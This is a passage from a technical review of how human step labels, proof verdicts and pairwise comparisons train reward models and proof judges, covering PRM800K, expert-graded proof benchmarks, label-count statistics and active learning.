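| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Scoring model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both scoring models helped a great deal, but the human step labels added almost nothing. Annotators checked the reasoning in 200 solutions per method, so the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions.

The model trained on final answers had apparently also learned to check the steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step rarely leads to the right answer.

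Final answers were a worse guide when used directly to reward the writing model. A model that started from five worked examples and was trained this way used faulty reasoning in 12.4% of its right answers. The figure fell to 5.5% when the reward came instead from the scoring model trained on final answers. Both percentages are rough because the annotators disagreed about many of these solutions.

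### PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions.

Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct, easy to verify and moves towards the solution. A neutral step is acceptable but makes no progress, or is technically valid but somewhat misleading. Everything else is negative. The neutral label let the researchers put off deciding how to treat doubtful steps, and they later found that counting them as positive worked best. Labellers knew the correct final answer but saw no worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards its method. To qualify, they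 had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

In nearly all of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step and left the later ones unlabelled, whereas Uesato and colleagues labelled the later steps incorrect. Lightman and colleagues argue that stopping there keeps the effort close to that of judging the whole solution yes or no, because someone who can't rely on a final answer has to look for the first mistake anyway. When the solution is wrong, the step labels add only the location of that mistake.

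The process reward model estimates the probability *p* that each step is correct, and the score of the whole solution is the product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

When a solution's score is the product of its step probabilities, one bad step can make the score very low. If nine steps have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.1, the product is 0.09. But the product also penalises length, as summed log-likelihood does. If every step has a probability of 0.97, a ten-step solution scores 0.74 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.54.

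Labelling obviously bad solutions does little to improve the model, so the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current process reward model. Unless the answer check had failed, the model had misjudged at least one step in each. They collected most of the data in ten rounds and retrained the model after each. Only 13% of the solutions in these rounds were correct, but 74% of the labelled steps were, because each wrong solution added all the correct steps before its first error and only one negative label.

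Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing solutions this way makes each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Human labels were too expensive for this test, so they trained small models on labels from the large process reward model. In the same experiments, retraining the model that chose the solutions made training unstable and brought no benefit. Their evidence supports choosing convincing mistakes to label, but not the repeated retraining they used for the real dataset.

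The large process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems when given up to 1,860 solutions per problem. A model trained on final answers did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The process reward model also did best on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for final-answer training and 61.3% for the most common answer.

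The two large scoring models had trained on different solutions, so the comparison between them was unfair. The researchers therefore trained small models on identical solutions with different labels, again from the large process reward model. Models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size, and their advantage grew with the dataset. That growth may explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference with only 1,560 solutions, although their problems were also easier.

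### Experts judging whole proofs

All these tests of PRM800K count a solution as correct if its final answer is right, but a right answer is a poor guide to whether a proof is valid. Dekoninck and colleagues had experts read models' full solutions to competition problems that have final answers. When the proof also had to be correct, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8%, and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

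The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs, written by six language models for 1,010 problems. About 84% of the problems are at high-school level. The researchers wanted about half of the proofs to be correct, so they added harder competitions when the models did too well. The 13 expert judges worked for four weeks and gave a short justification with each verdict.

They then trained a proof judge, a scoring model that gives a verdict on a whole proof. They started from R1-Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model with eight billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO. The model reasoned about a proof and gave a verdict, and the human labels determined the reward. They trained it on 1,733 proofs and tested it on 292 proofs of other problems. The other models in the table had no special training for the task.

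| Judge | Accuracy, one verdict | Accuracy, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B before training | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B after training | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |

Only 36% of the test proofs are correct, so a judge that rejected everything would score 64%. GPT-4.1 scored lower than that, and the small model scored only about seven points higher before training. Most of the figures have a margin of error of about four points, and perhaps 5% of the expert verdicts are wrong, so the test can't show whether the trained model with five votes is better or worse than GPT-5.

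Voting helped the trained model by 4.3 points but the untrained one by only 0.6, which suggests that the untrained model made the same mistakes each time. The trained model's mistakes were still far from independent. If they had been independent, a majority of five verdicts would have been right about 97% of the time.

Models also tended to be worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs. For example, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of those by three other models. Showing the judges a reference solution made no significant difference.

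The trained judge did much less well on unfamiliar material. In an appendix, Dekoninck and colleagues report testing it on 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. It scored 75.0%, up from 72.1% before training. This three-point gain is within the margin of error, whereas the earlier gain was 13 points. GPT-5 scored 83.6%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, tested the same judge on 238 proofs of their own. It scored 64.6%, below the 71.6% of the model it was trained from, although it scored 82.0% on the Open Proof Corpus. Their own judge of the same size scored 76.8% on their proofs and 75.7% on the corpus. It was trained on about 20,000 proofs from more varied sources, which they think explains its more even performance. The proportion of correct proofs in each test set may also matter. In theirs, 59% are correct, so a judge whose training biased it towards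 marking proofs as flawed would be at a disadvantage.

### Checking the judge's criticisms

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) also trained a proof judge on expert verdicts, but their scale has three levels instead of two. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scores 0. The middle level covers borderline proofs that a yes-or-no label would have to mark as either correct or incorrect.

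The judge writes an analysis of the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score *s′*. If the experts' score is *s*, the reward is

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the response follows the required form and 0 otherwise. If the experts gave a proof 0, the judge earns 1 for a score of 0, half a point for 0.5 and nothing for 1.

This reward favours the middle score when the judge is unsure. Suppose the judge gives a proof a 40% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of 0.5 and a 40% chance of 1. Answering 0 or 1 earns 0.5 on average, while answering 0.5 earns 0.6.

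A more serious flaw is that the reward does not depend on the judge's analysis. Suppose a proof omits a necessary case and the experts give it 0. A judge that overlooks the omission, objects to a sound step and also gives 0 earns the full reward. Training can therefore reinforce inventing errors in proofs that are flawed for other reasons.

Shao and colleagues dealt with this by having experts grade the analyses too. The experts gave each analysis 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the alleged problems existed and justified the score. The researchers trained a second model, which they call a meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied the judge's reward by its output:

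R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

In the example, an R_meta of 0 for the invented objection would cancel the whole reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier itself produced the quality figures, so some of the rise could reflect analyses that it rates higher without their being better. Expert grades would have been stronger evidence.

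The judge then served as a reward model for the model that writes the proofs. The writer had to assess its own proof as well, and its reward was

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta,

where *s* is now the judge's score, *s′* is the writer's own and R_meta is the grade for its self-assessment. (The reward is zero if the format is wrong.) A worthless proof that the writer presents as perfect earns nothing. The same proof with an accurate account of its errors earns 0.24, and a correct proof that the writer rightly calls correct earns 1. The writer therefore gains something by admitting failure, but much more by fixing the proof.

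As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The judge analyses each new proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks several times whether the problem is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof receives that score.
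4. If no reported problem passes, the proof receives a 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose eight analyses give a proof five 1s, two scores of 0.5 and one 0, and confirming one analysis with the lowest score is enough to label the proof. If the meta-verifier confirms the criticism behind the 0, the proof gets a 0 despite the five 1s, because one fatal error invalidates a proof. If it confirms only the smaller problems behind the 0.5s, the proof gets no automatic label.

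In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements. The method still depends on the judge finding the error at least once, so proofs whose only errors are of a kind it always misses would be wrongly labelled 1.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large search guided by its own checking. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the trained judge's scores.

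### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges reject a flawed proof without finding what is wrong with it. It used 888 proofs by language models, on problems from undergraduate courses up to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end and recorded the first fatal error, which invalidates the argument, and every small error that a minor correction would fix.

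Kong and colleagues deliberately had annotators continue past the first mistake. If a proof has a slip of notation in step 2 and a missing case in step 7, an annotator who stops at step 2 never reaches the more serious error. Stopping early is less of a problem in school mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues had short solutions and told annotators to mark only major mistakes.

The researchers first scored judges on their verdicts alone. They then had another language model compare each judge's reasons with the experts' analysis. In these comparisons, the model agreed with people 96.7% of the time. Balanced F1 is 2ab / (a + b), where *a* is the accuracy on valid proofs and *b* is the accuracy on flawed ones. It is low if either accuracy is low, so a judge can't score well by accepting or rejecting every proof. All the figures are percentages.

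| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected with sound reasons | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

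GPT-5.5 gave inadequate reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. When scoring also required adequate reasons, balanced F1 fell by an average of 9.0 points across the 11 models tested. Yes-or-no labels don't distinguish correct rejections with adequate reasons from those without, in testing or in training.

Judges also differed greatly in strictness. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof and most of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 caught many more errors but rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a mistake. The test is harder than ordinary proof checking because Kong and colleagues favoured proofs that had received conflicting verdicts when another model checked them repeatedly.

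Models that wrote better proofs were not always better at judging them. On 31 problems used for both tasks, the better proof writers were usually better at rejecting flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78). The correlation between proof writing and balanced F1 was only 0.21, partly because some of the models that wrote the best proofs were too strict as judges.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own judge, starting from a model with 35 billion parameters and using about 2,000 expert annotations. They tested several versions on 94 held-out proofs, scoring only the verdicts.

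| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More expert annotations | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Accept only if eight checks all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

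Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts, though with 94 proofs the difference is only a few cases. The largest gain came from balancing the data. The extra annotations covered mostly flawed proofs, so the judge became too ready to reject. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 of the results as examples of valid proofs. The final version beat GPT-5.5, which scored 70.6 on the same proofs.

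Rewarding only the verdict can also make training collapse. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge guessing at random is right about half the time, so bad reasoning often earns a reward. In their experiments, judges began to repeat phrases, interrupt themselves or reach abrupt conclusions, but still gave some correct verdicts. Rewarding these responses made them more common, and the judge often deteriorated badly within five to ten updates. Yang and colleagues therefore used another language model to withhold the reward from garbled responses, which made up 0.6% to 2.0% of one sample. This filter doesn't catch fluent descriptions of errors that don't exist.

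### Proof judges in late 2026

In *LeanPRM* (October 2026), Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues compared small trained judges with leading commercial models. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, once on PRM800K and once on proofs with step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. In both cases, they labelled every step after the first error incorrect, as Uesato and colleagues had done.

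ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first error in short solutions. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench contain much harder mathematics, including proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both average a judge's accuracy on correct proofs with its accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing gives a score of 50. A malformed answer counts as wrong, which can push a score below 50.

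| Judge | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean-labelled proofs | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

Training on the human labels from 2023 brought a very small model almost level with the best commercial ones at judging short solutions. The same model performed close to chance on olympiad proofs, accepting about 79% of them although human graders had given full marks to only 30%. Training on Lean-labelled proofs worked better for judging proofs, but this doesn't show that Lean's labels are better than human ones, because the two training sets also contain different kinds of mathematics.

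The commercial models were far ahead on the harder tests without special training, though even Claude Fable 5.1 misjudged roughly one olympiad proof in seven. They also shared many of their errors. On another test of 200 proofs with labels from Lean, four commercial models all disagreed with the labels on the same 26. Some of those labels may be wrong, since an audit of the unfiltered data found that many steps marked as mathematical errors were sound. If the labels are right, a vote among the four models would not have corrected any of the 26.

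## How many judgements are enough

Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote that one version of their scoring model needed "only ~5k binary annotations". Whether 5,000 is enough depends on the goal. The easiest goal is to beat a simple baseline such as likelihood. A harder one is to reach a plateau, where more labels no longer improve the model. A third is to match human agreement, so that the model predicts a person's judgement as well as another person could. A model may beat likelihood with far fewer labels than it needs to reach a plateau, and a small model may plateau well below human agreement.

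A project can count judgements, rationales or distinct questions, and these counts are easy to confuse. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes PRM800K as having 75,000 questions, but the dataset has 75,000 solutions to only 12,000 problems.

The number of questions matters because rationales for the same question resemble one another. Five explanations of the auditorium answer share a setting and a conclusion, so the fifth probably teaches a model less than an explanation of something new. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. If *n* observations come in groups of *m*, and observations in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

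n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 4,500 explanations in groups of five, that is 4,500 if ρ is 0, 2,500 if ρ is 0.2 and only 900 if ρ is 1. The formula is for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide to training a model.

### What the 5,000 votes achieved

The figure of 5,000 is for one task and consists of one vote on each of 4,500 training explanations, which cover 900 questions, and one on each of about 500 validation explanations. It excludes the test set, where three people judged each of 1,250 explanations. Anyone who repeats the method will also need a test set. In all, Wiegreffe and colleagues collected about 19,000 votes per task, nearly four times the 5,000.

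With single votes, the model beat likelihood on CommonsenseQA by 5.4 points in selection accuracy and 14 points in average precision. On SNLI, it led by 6.5 and 16 points.

The study's main results all come from models trained on 900 questions, so the study doesn't show whether or where performance plateaus. Perhaps 450 questions would have worked just as well, or 9,000 would have worked much better. The gap to the oracle bound doesn't settle this, because part of that gap comes from erratic judges.

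The published votes allow a rough comparison between the model and a single human judge. In the CommonsenseQA training data, when one judge accepted an explanation, the other two both accepted it 53% of the time. For SNLI the figure was 51%. When the model trained on majority labels chose one explanation from five, any two given judges would both have accepted it about 69% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SNLI. The model's choice was therefore a better predictor of two judges' acceptance than one person's approval on CommonsenseQA, and a slightly worse one on SNLI. But the comparison favours the model, because it chose only one explanation from five, while a judge could accept several. A person asked for the single best explanation would probably have done better.

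### The error that random seeds leave out

The 250 test questions are a sample, and a different 250 would have given a different result. If a method succeeds on a share *p* of *n* questions, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The single-vote model's 57.4% on CommonsenseQA has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points from the choice of test questions, so the true figure could easily be six points higher or lower. Wiegreffe and colleagues report an error of 2.8 points for the same result, but this covers only the variation between random seeds. They tested every version on the same questions, so their figure doesn't account for the possibility that those questions were unusually easy. Combining the two sources gives an error of about 4.2 points.

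Conversely, error bars can cover the choice of test prompts but leave out the variation between seeds. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) note this about their error bars in *FLOORA*, which trained small language models to draw floor plans for apartment buildings and used an AI judge to compare the results with those of other models.

Suppose one treats the scores of the trained model and likelihood as results from two separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then about 4.5 points, and a lead of 5.4 points on CommonsenseQA could easily be luck. However, both methods chose from the same candidates for the same questions. If both choices succeed or both fail, the question doesn't favour either method, however easy or hard it is. Only the questions where one method succeeds and the other fails matter. Let *b* be the number where only the trained model succeeds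 and *c* the number where only likelihood does. The lead is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose *b* is 40 and *c* is 26. The lead is then 5.6 points, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Pairing makes the standard error smaller than the 4.5 points for separate samples, but it is still too large to rule out luck.

For SNLI, the published counts put an upper limit on the paired standard error. The model trained on majority labels chose a different explanation from the greedy one on 91 questions, and selection by likelihood did so on nine, so the two methods' choices differed on at most 100 questions. Even if one method had succeeded and the other failed on all 100, the standard error would have been 4.0 points, compared with 4.3 for separate samples. The real number of such questions must be much lower, because judges often rejected both explanations.

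Selection accuracy therefore gives suggestive evidence on each dataset, and somewhat stronger evidence for the two together. The leads of 14 and 16 points in average precision are too large to be luck. The sampling error of average precision has no simple formula, but one can estimate it by drawing 250 questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's five explanations together, and repeating this thousands of times. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues did this for a test in which ten people voted on each of 100 prompts. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent would have made their result look more certain than it was.

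Measuring accuracy precisely can take more judgements than training. Wiegreffe and colleagues would have needed about 2,400 test questions to bring the standard error of one accuracy figure down to one percentage point. With five explanations per question and three votes per explanation, that is about 36,000 judgements, eight times as many as the single-vote model was trained on.

### Learning curves

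A learning curve shows how performance changes as the number of labels grows. The classic example for reward models is in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), for which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models of different sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. With all the data, a 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single person.

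A curve like this has no obvious plateau, but each further gain of the same size takes more comparisons. Three doublings, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, add about 3.3 points of accuracy. If the trend continued, the next 3.3 points would take another 448,000. How many comparisons are enough therefore depends on how much the extra accuracy matters.

*FLOORA* has a more recent curve. Practising architects rated, ranked and corrected floor plans, and the researchers retrained their models on the first 1,500 examples, the first 3,000 and so on up to 9,000. Performance generally improved, with the largest gains at 3,000 and 9,000 examples. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues describe the overall pattern as diminishing returns, and results on artificial building outlines did level off early. But the large gain at 9,000, mainly on real building outlines, does not suggest a plateau. The later examples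 may also have been better, because by then the architects were correcting plans from improved models. The curve shows how often the generated plans passed automatic checks, such as whether rooms overlapped, not how accurately the reward model predicted the architects' preferences.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared several ways of collecting pairwise choices. In the conventional method, the initial language model writes all the responses, and training begins only after all the choices have been collected. In their method, the language model and the reward model both learn after every 64 choices, so later choices concern the improved model's responses. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt. The reward model has 100 small additional networks that each predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and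 the system collects a choice on the pair for which these predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

A method that learned continuously and selected informative pairs matched the conventional method while using fewer than 20,000 judgements instead of 200,000. Each judgement concerned a different prompt, so the number of prompts fell as sharply as the number of judgements. Continuous learning alone was much better than the conventional method, and selecting informative pairs improved the results further.

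However, no people took part. A reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated every choice. The same model also scored the final results, so the method was tested against only one consistent set of preferences. Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices would match a billion used conventionally, but that projection extends the conventional curve to 5,000 times the largest amount they tested.

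The reward models in these two 2026 studies learned from comparisons instead of yes-or-no judgements, and neither study is about rationales. A project with its own rationales can plot how its scoring model improves with more data, without buying more labels. It can retrain the model on a random quarter and a random half of the questions, then check whether going from half to all of them still helped.

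The table compares the label counts of several studies. A dash means that the count is unclear.

| Study | Task and model | Judgements | Texts judged | Questions | What the labels achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegreffe and colleagues, single votes | Short explanations, T0-3B | 4,500 | 4,500 | 900 | Beat likelihood |
| Uesato and colleagues | Steps in school mathematics, process reward model | 9,856, from marking first mistakes | 1,560 | 530 | No clear gain over final-answer labels |
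| Lightman and colleagues | Steps in competition mathematics, model based on GPT-4 | About 800,000 | 75,000 | 12,000 | Beat the most common answer and final-answer training |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Whole proofs, R1-Qwen3-8B | About 1,700 | 1,733 | Fewer than 1,010 | With five votes, 88.1% accuracy, close to the 90.4% agreement between experts |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries, up to 13 billion parameters | 64,000 comparisons | – | – | Approached one person's accuracy, still improving |
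| Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues | Floor plans, 0.6 billion parameters | 90,000 comparisons | – | – | Still improving at the largest size on the curve |
| Asghari and colleagues | General requests, Gemma with 9 billion parameters | Under 20,000 simulated choices | Under 40,000 | Under 20,000 | Matched 200,000 choices used conventionally |

A proof judge came close to human agreement after training on fewer than 2,000 expert verdicts, but it started from a model that could already reason about mathematics. It improved little on the Putnam proofs, so the result holds only for proofs like those it trained on. In a study of school mathematics, nearly 10,000 step labels gave no clear benefit over the competing labels, which were free and already worked well.

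### Starting from a better model and choosing better items

A stronger starting model has less to learn from the labels. With the same majority labels, T0-3B scored 4.5 points higher than the smaller T5-Large in selection accuracy on CommonsenseQA. That is as large as many of the gains other researchers have achieved with more data.

ProcessBench scores show how far starting models have improved. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K, and it scored 56.5. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a smaller but newer model, which scored 74.3 before any training on PRM800K. The newer model evidently started with much of the ability that the older one had to learn from human judgements.

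The choice of items matters too. A label carries the most information when its answer is hardest to predict. If the chance of a yes is *p*, the average information in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A yes-or-no judgement carries an average of 1 bit of information when yes and no are equally likely. This falls to 0.87 bits when 29.4% of the answers are yes, as with majority labels on SNLI, and to 0.62 bits when 15.6% are, as with unanimous labels. A balanced set of labels is therefore more informative than an unbalanced one of the same size. The mix of yes and no labels can even matter more than their number, as Kong and colleagues found when extra annotations of mostly flawed proofs made their judge too strict.

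Active learning applies the same idea to single items by using a partly trained model to choose which ones to label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists several ways to choose, such as taking the items with the least certain predictions or those on which several models give different predictions. Duan and colleagues combined both methods for a process reward model. They attached several output layers, or heads, to one language model, so that each step of a solution received several estimates of the probability that it was correct. They requested labels for a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average estimate was between 0.05 and 0.95 or the estimates had a standard deviation above 0.005.

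Suppose five heads all give a step a probability of 0.99. The model is confident and the heads agree, so this step gives no reason to collect a label. If the heads instead give 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94, the average is still a confident 0.97, but the standard deviation of 0.018 is high enough for the solution to qualify for labelling. The solution also qualifies if all five heads give 0.60, because the model is then unsure.

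On a pool of 100,000 solutions, labelling half of them this way gave a ProcessBench score of 67.3, the same as labelling all of them. Labelling a random half scored 3.3 points lower. Labelling 62.5% this way raised the score to 68.0, slightly above the full-pool score. These figures come from the best of a dozen settings of the two thresholds, so they are somewhat optimistic, but most of the other settings also beat random selection.

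The labels came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't show that half as many labels from people would give the same result. People disagree with each other about explanations much more than a model disagrees with itself about arithmetic. If half of all judges would accept an explanation and half would reject it, a perfectly trained scoring model gives it 0.5. A rule that selects uncertain items will keep selecting such explanations, although more votes on them improve the model little. Disagreement between heads is a better basis for selection, because it should shrink once the model has learned that people are divided.

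Active learning is also less convenient with human judges. Duan and colleagues' model selected new items after every small batch, whereas people work in rounds that take days or weeks. Slower rounds may do little harm, though, since Lightman and colleagues found no benefit in repeatedly retraining the model that selected items.

### Step labels without people

Step labels are the most expensive kind, so researchers have looked for ways to produce them automatically. A common method is to have a model continue a solution several times from a given step. If the continuations reach the right final answer, the step counts as correct. This requires no human judges, but according to *SCAN* (2025), the labels are noisy and take a lot of compute to produce.

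Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team used eight continuations and labelled a step correct if at least one of them reached the right answer. The label therefore measures whether the model can still reach the right answer from that step, not whether the step is correct. In the solution about Sam's bread sales, step 2 contains an error, but the solution recovers in the next step and the answer is right. If a model recovers from a faulty step only 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the step will probably be labelled correct. On a hard problem, a correct step can be labelled an error. If the model has only a 5% chance of reaching the right answer from that step, all eight continuations will fail 66% of the time.

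The researchers compared these sampled labels with human labels from PRM800K and labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model they asked to check each step. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set of labels. The last column is the percentage of right answers when the model chooses among eight solutions, averaged over seven test sets.

| Training labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (ProcessBench) | Choosing among eight solutions |
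|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| None: most common answer | – | – | 66.2 |
| Oracle bound | – | – | 74.7 |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, although there were less than a third as many of them. Their advantage was greatest on hard problems. On olympiad problems, the model trained on human labels recognised 87.3% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 41.3% for the model trained on sampled labels. The human labels covered different solutions, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels. The two automatic methods labelled the same solutions, so the difference between them must come from the labels. The judge was a 2024 model, and a current one would do better.

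The order reverses in the last column, though the differences are small and none of the models beats choosing the most common answer. In that column, a solution with the right answer counts as a success even if its reasoning is faulty, so catching the fault doesn't improve a scoring model's result. A team may therefore need many human step labels if it wants sound reasoning, but none if it only wants right answers.

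Zhang and colleagues also kept only the solutions for which the sampled labels and the language model agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the language model's labels.

Another approach is to combine a few human step labels with many final-answer labels. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, used a random 20% of PRM800K this way. Their model estimates two probabilities for each step. The break probability α is the chance that the step introduces an error into reasoning that was valid so far, and the repair probability β is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If *g* is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, then afterwards it is

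g′ = g(1 − α) + (1 − g)β.

Here is the bread solution again, with invented probabilities. The first step is fine and leaves *g* at 0.98. The second contains the wrong subtraction, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, so *g* falls to 0.10. The third starts from the correct total of 65, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, so *g* rises to about 0.82. Without a repair probability, *g* would have stayed below 0.10.

A final-answer label indicates whether the last value of *g* should be high or low, and the formula lets training pass this information back to every step. Human step labels tie the intermediate values to what people consider valid. The table shows what each kind of label contributed. The middle column is the average percentage of correct answers on MATH500 when the model chooses among 8 to 128 solutions.

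| Training labels | Choosing a solution | Finding the first error (ProcessBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 72.0 | 58.3 |
| Final-answer labels only | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4 | 65.8 |

Adding the human labels to the final-answer labels made the model almost no better at choosing solutions, but raised its score for finding errors by 9.6 points. The model trained on both kinds of label was also about as good at choosing solutions as the Qwen team's released process reward model (74.4 against 74.1), which was trained on far more step labels.

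Final-answer labels save effort only where the right answer is known and the model can get it wrong. They would be useless for the auditorium explanations, which all support the same answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn more generally that automatic feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

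### Twenty-six million comparisons

Some developers of general reward models have instead collected as much data as possible. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets and trained their models on the 26 million that passed their checks. Their best eight-billion-parameter model outperformed every earlier open reward model, including some almost nine times its size, on all seven benchmarks they used.

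The number of pairs explains only part of this. In an experiment with an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model, but about 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of that version, were enough to beat the previous best open model. Performance kept rising with more checked pairs and had not levelled off.

People did only a small part of the checking. In each of eight rounds, annotators verified some pairs, and the researchers looked for the ones that the current reward model got wrong. They then retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. The number they retrieved for each verified pair depended on *p*, the reward model's probability that the human-preferred response would win. They retrieved eight when *p* was 0.5 or less, and 8(1 − *p*), rounded up, when it was higher, so a pair with *p* = 0.6 led to four new pairs and one with *p* =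 0.9 led to one. Language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. A final stage checked the remaining millions of pairs without people.

In a test of the first round, filtering by language models without human examples raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points over the starting model, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Liu and colleagues also had the same annotators check comparable sets of pairs under different conditions. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good response to that request should contain, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models to check facts and run code. A few minutes spent checking one response may help more than several quick votes, at least where there are facts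 to check.

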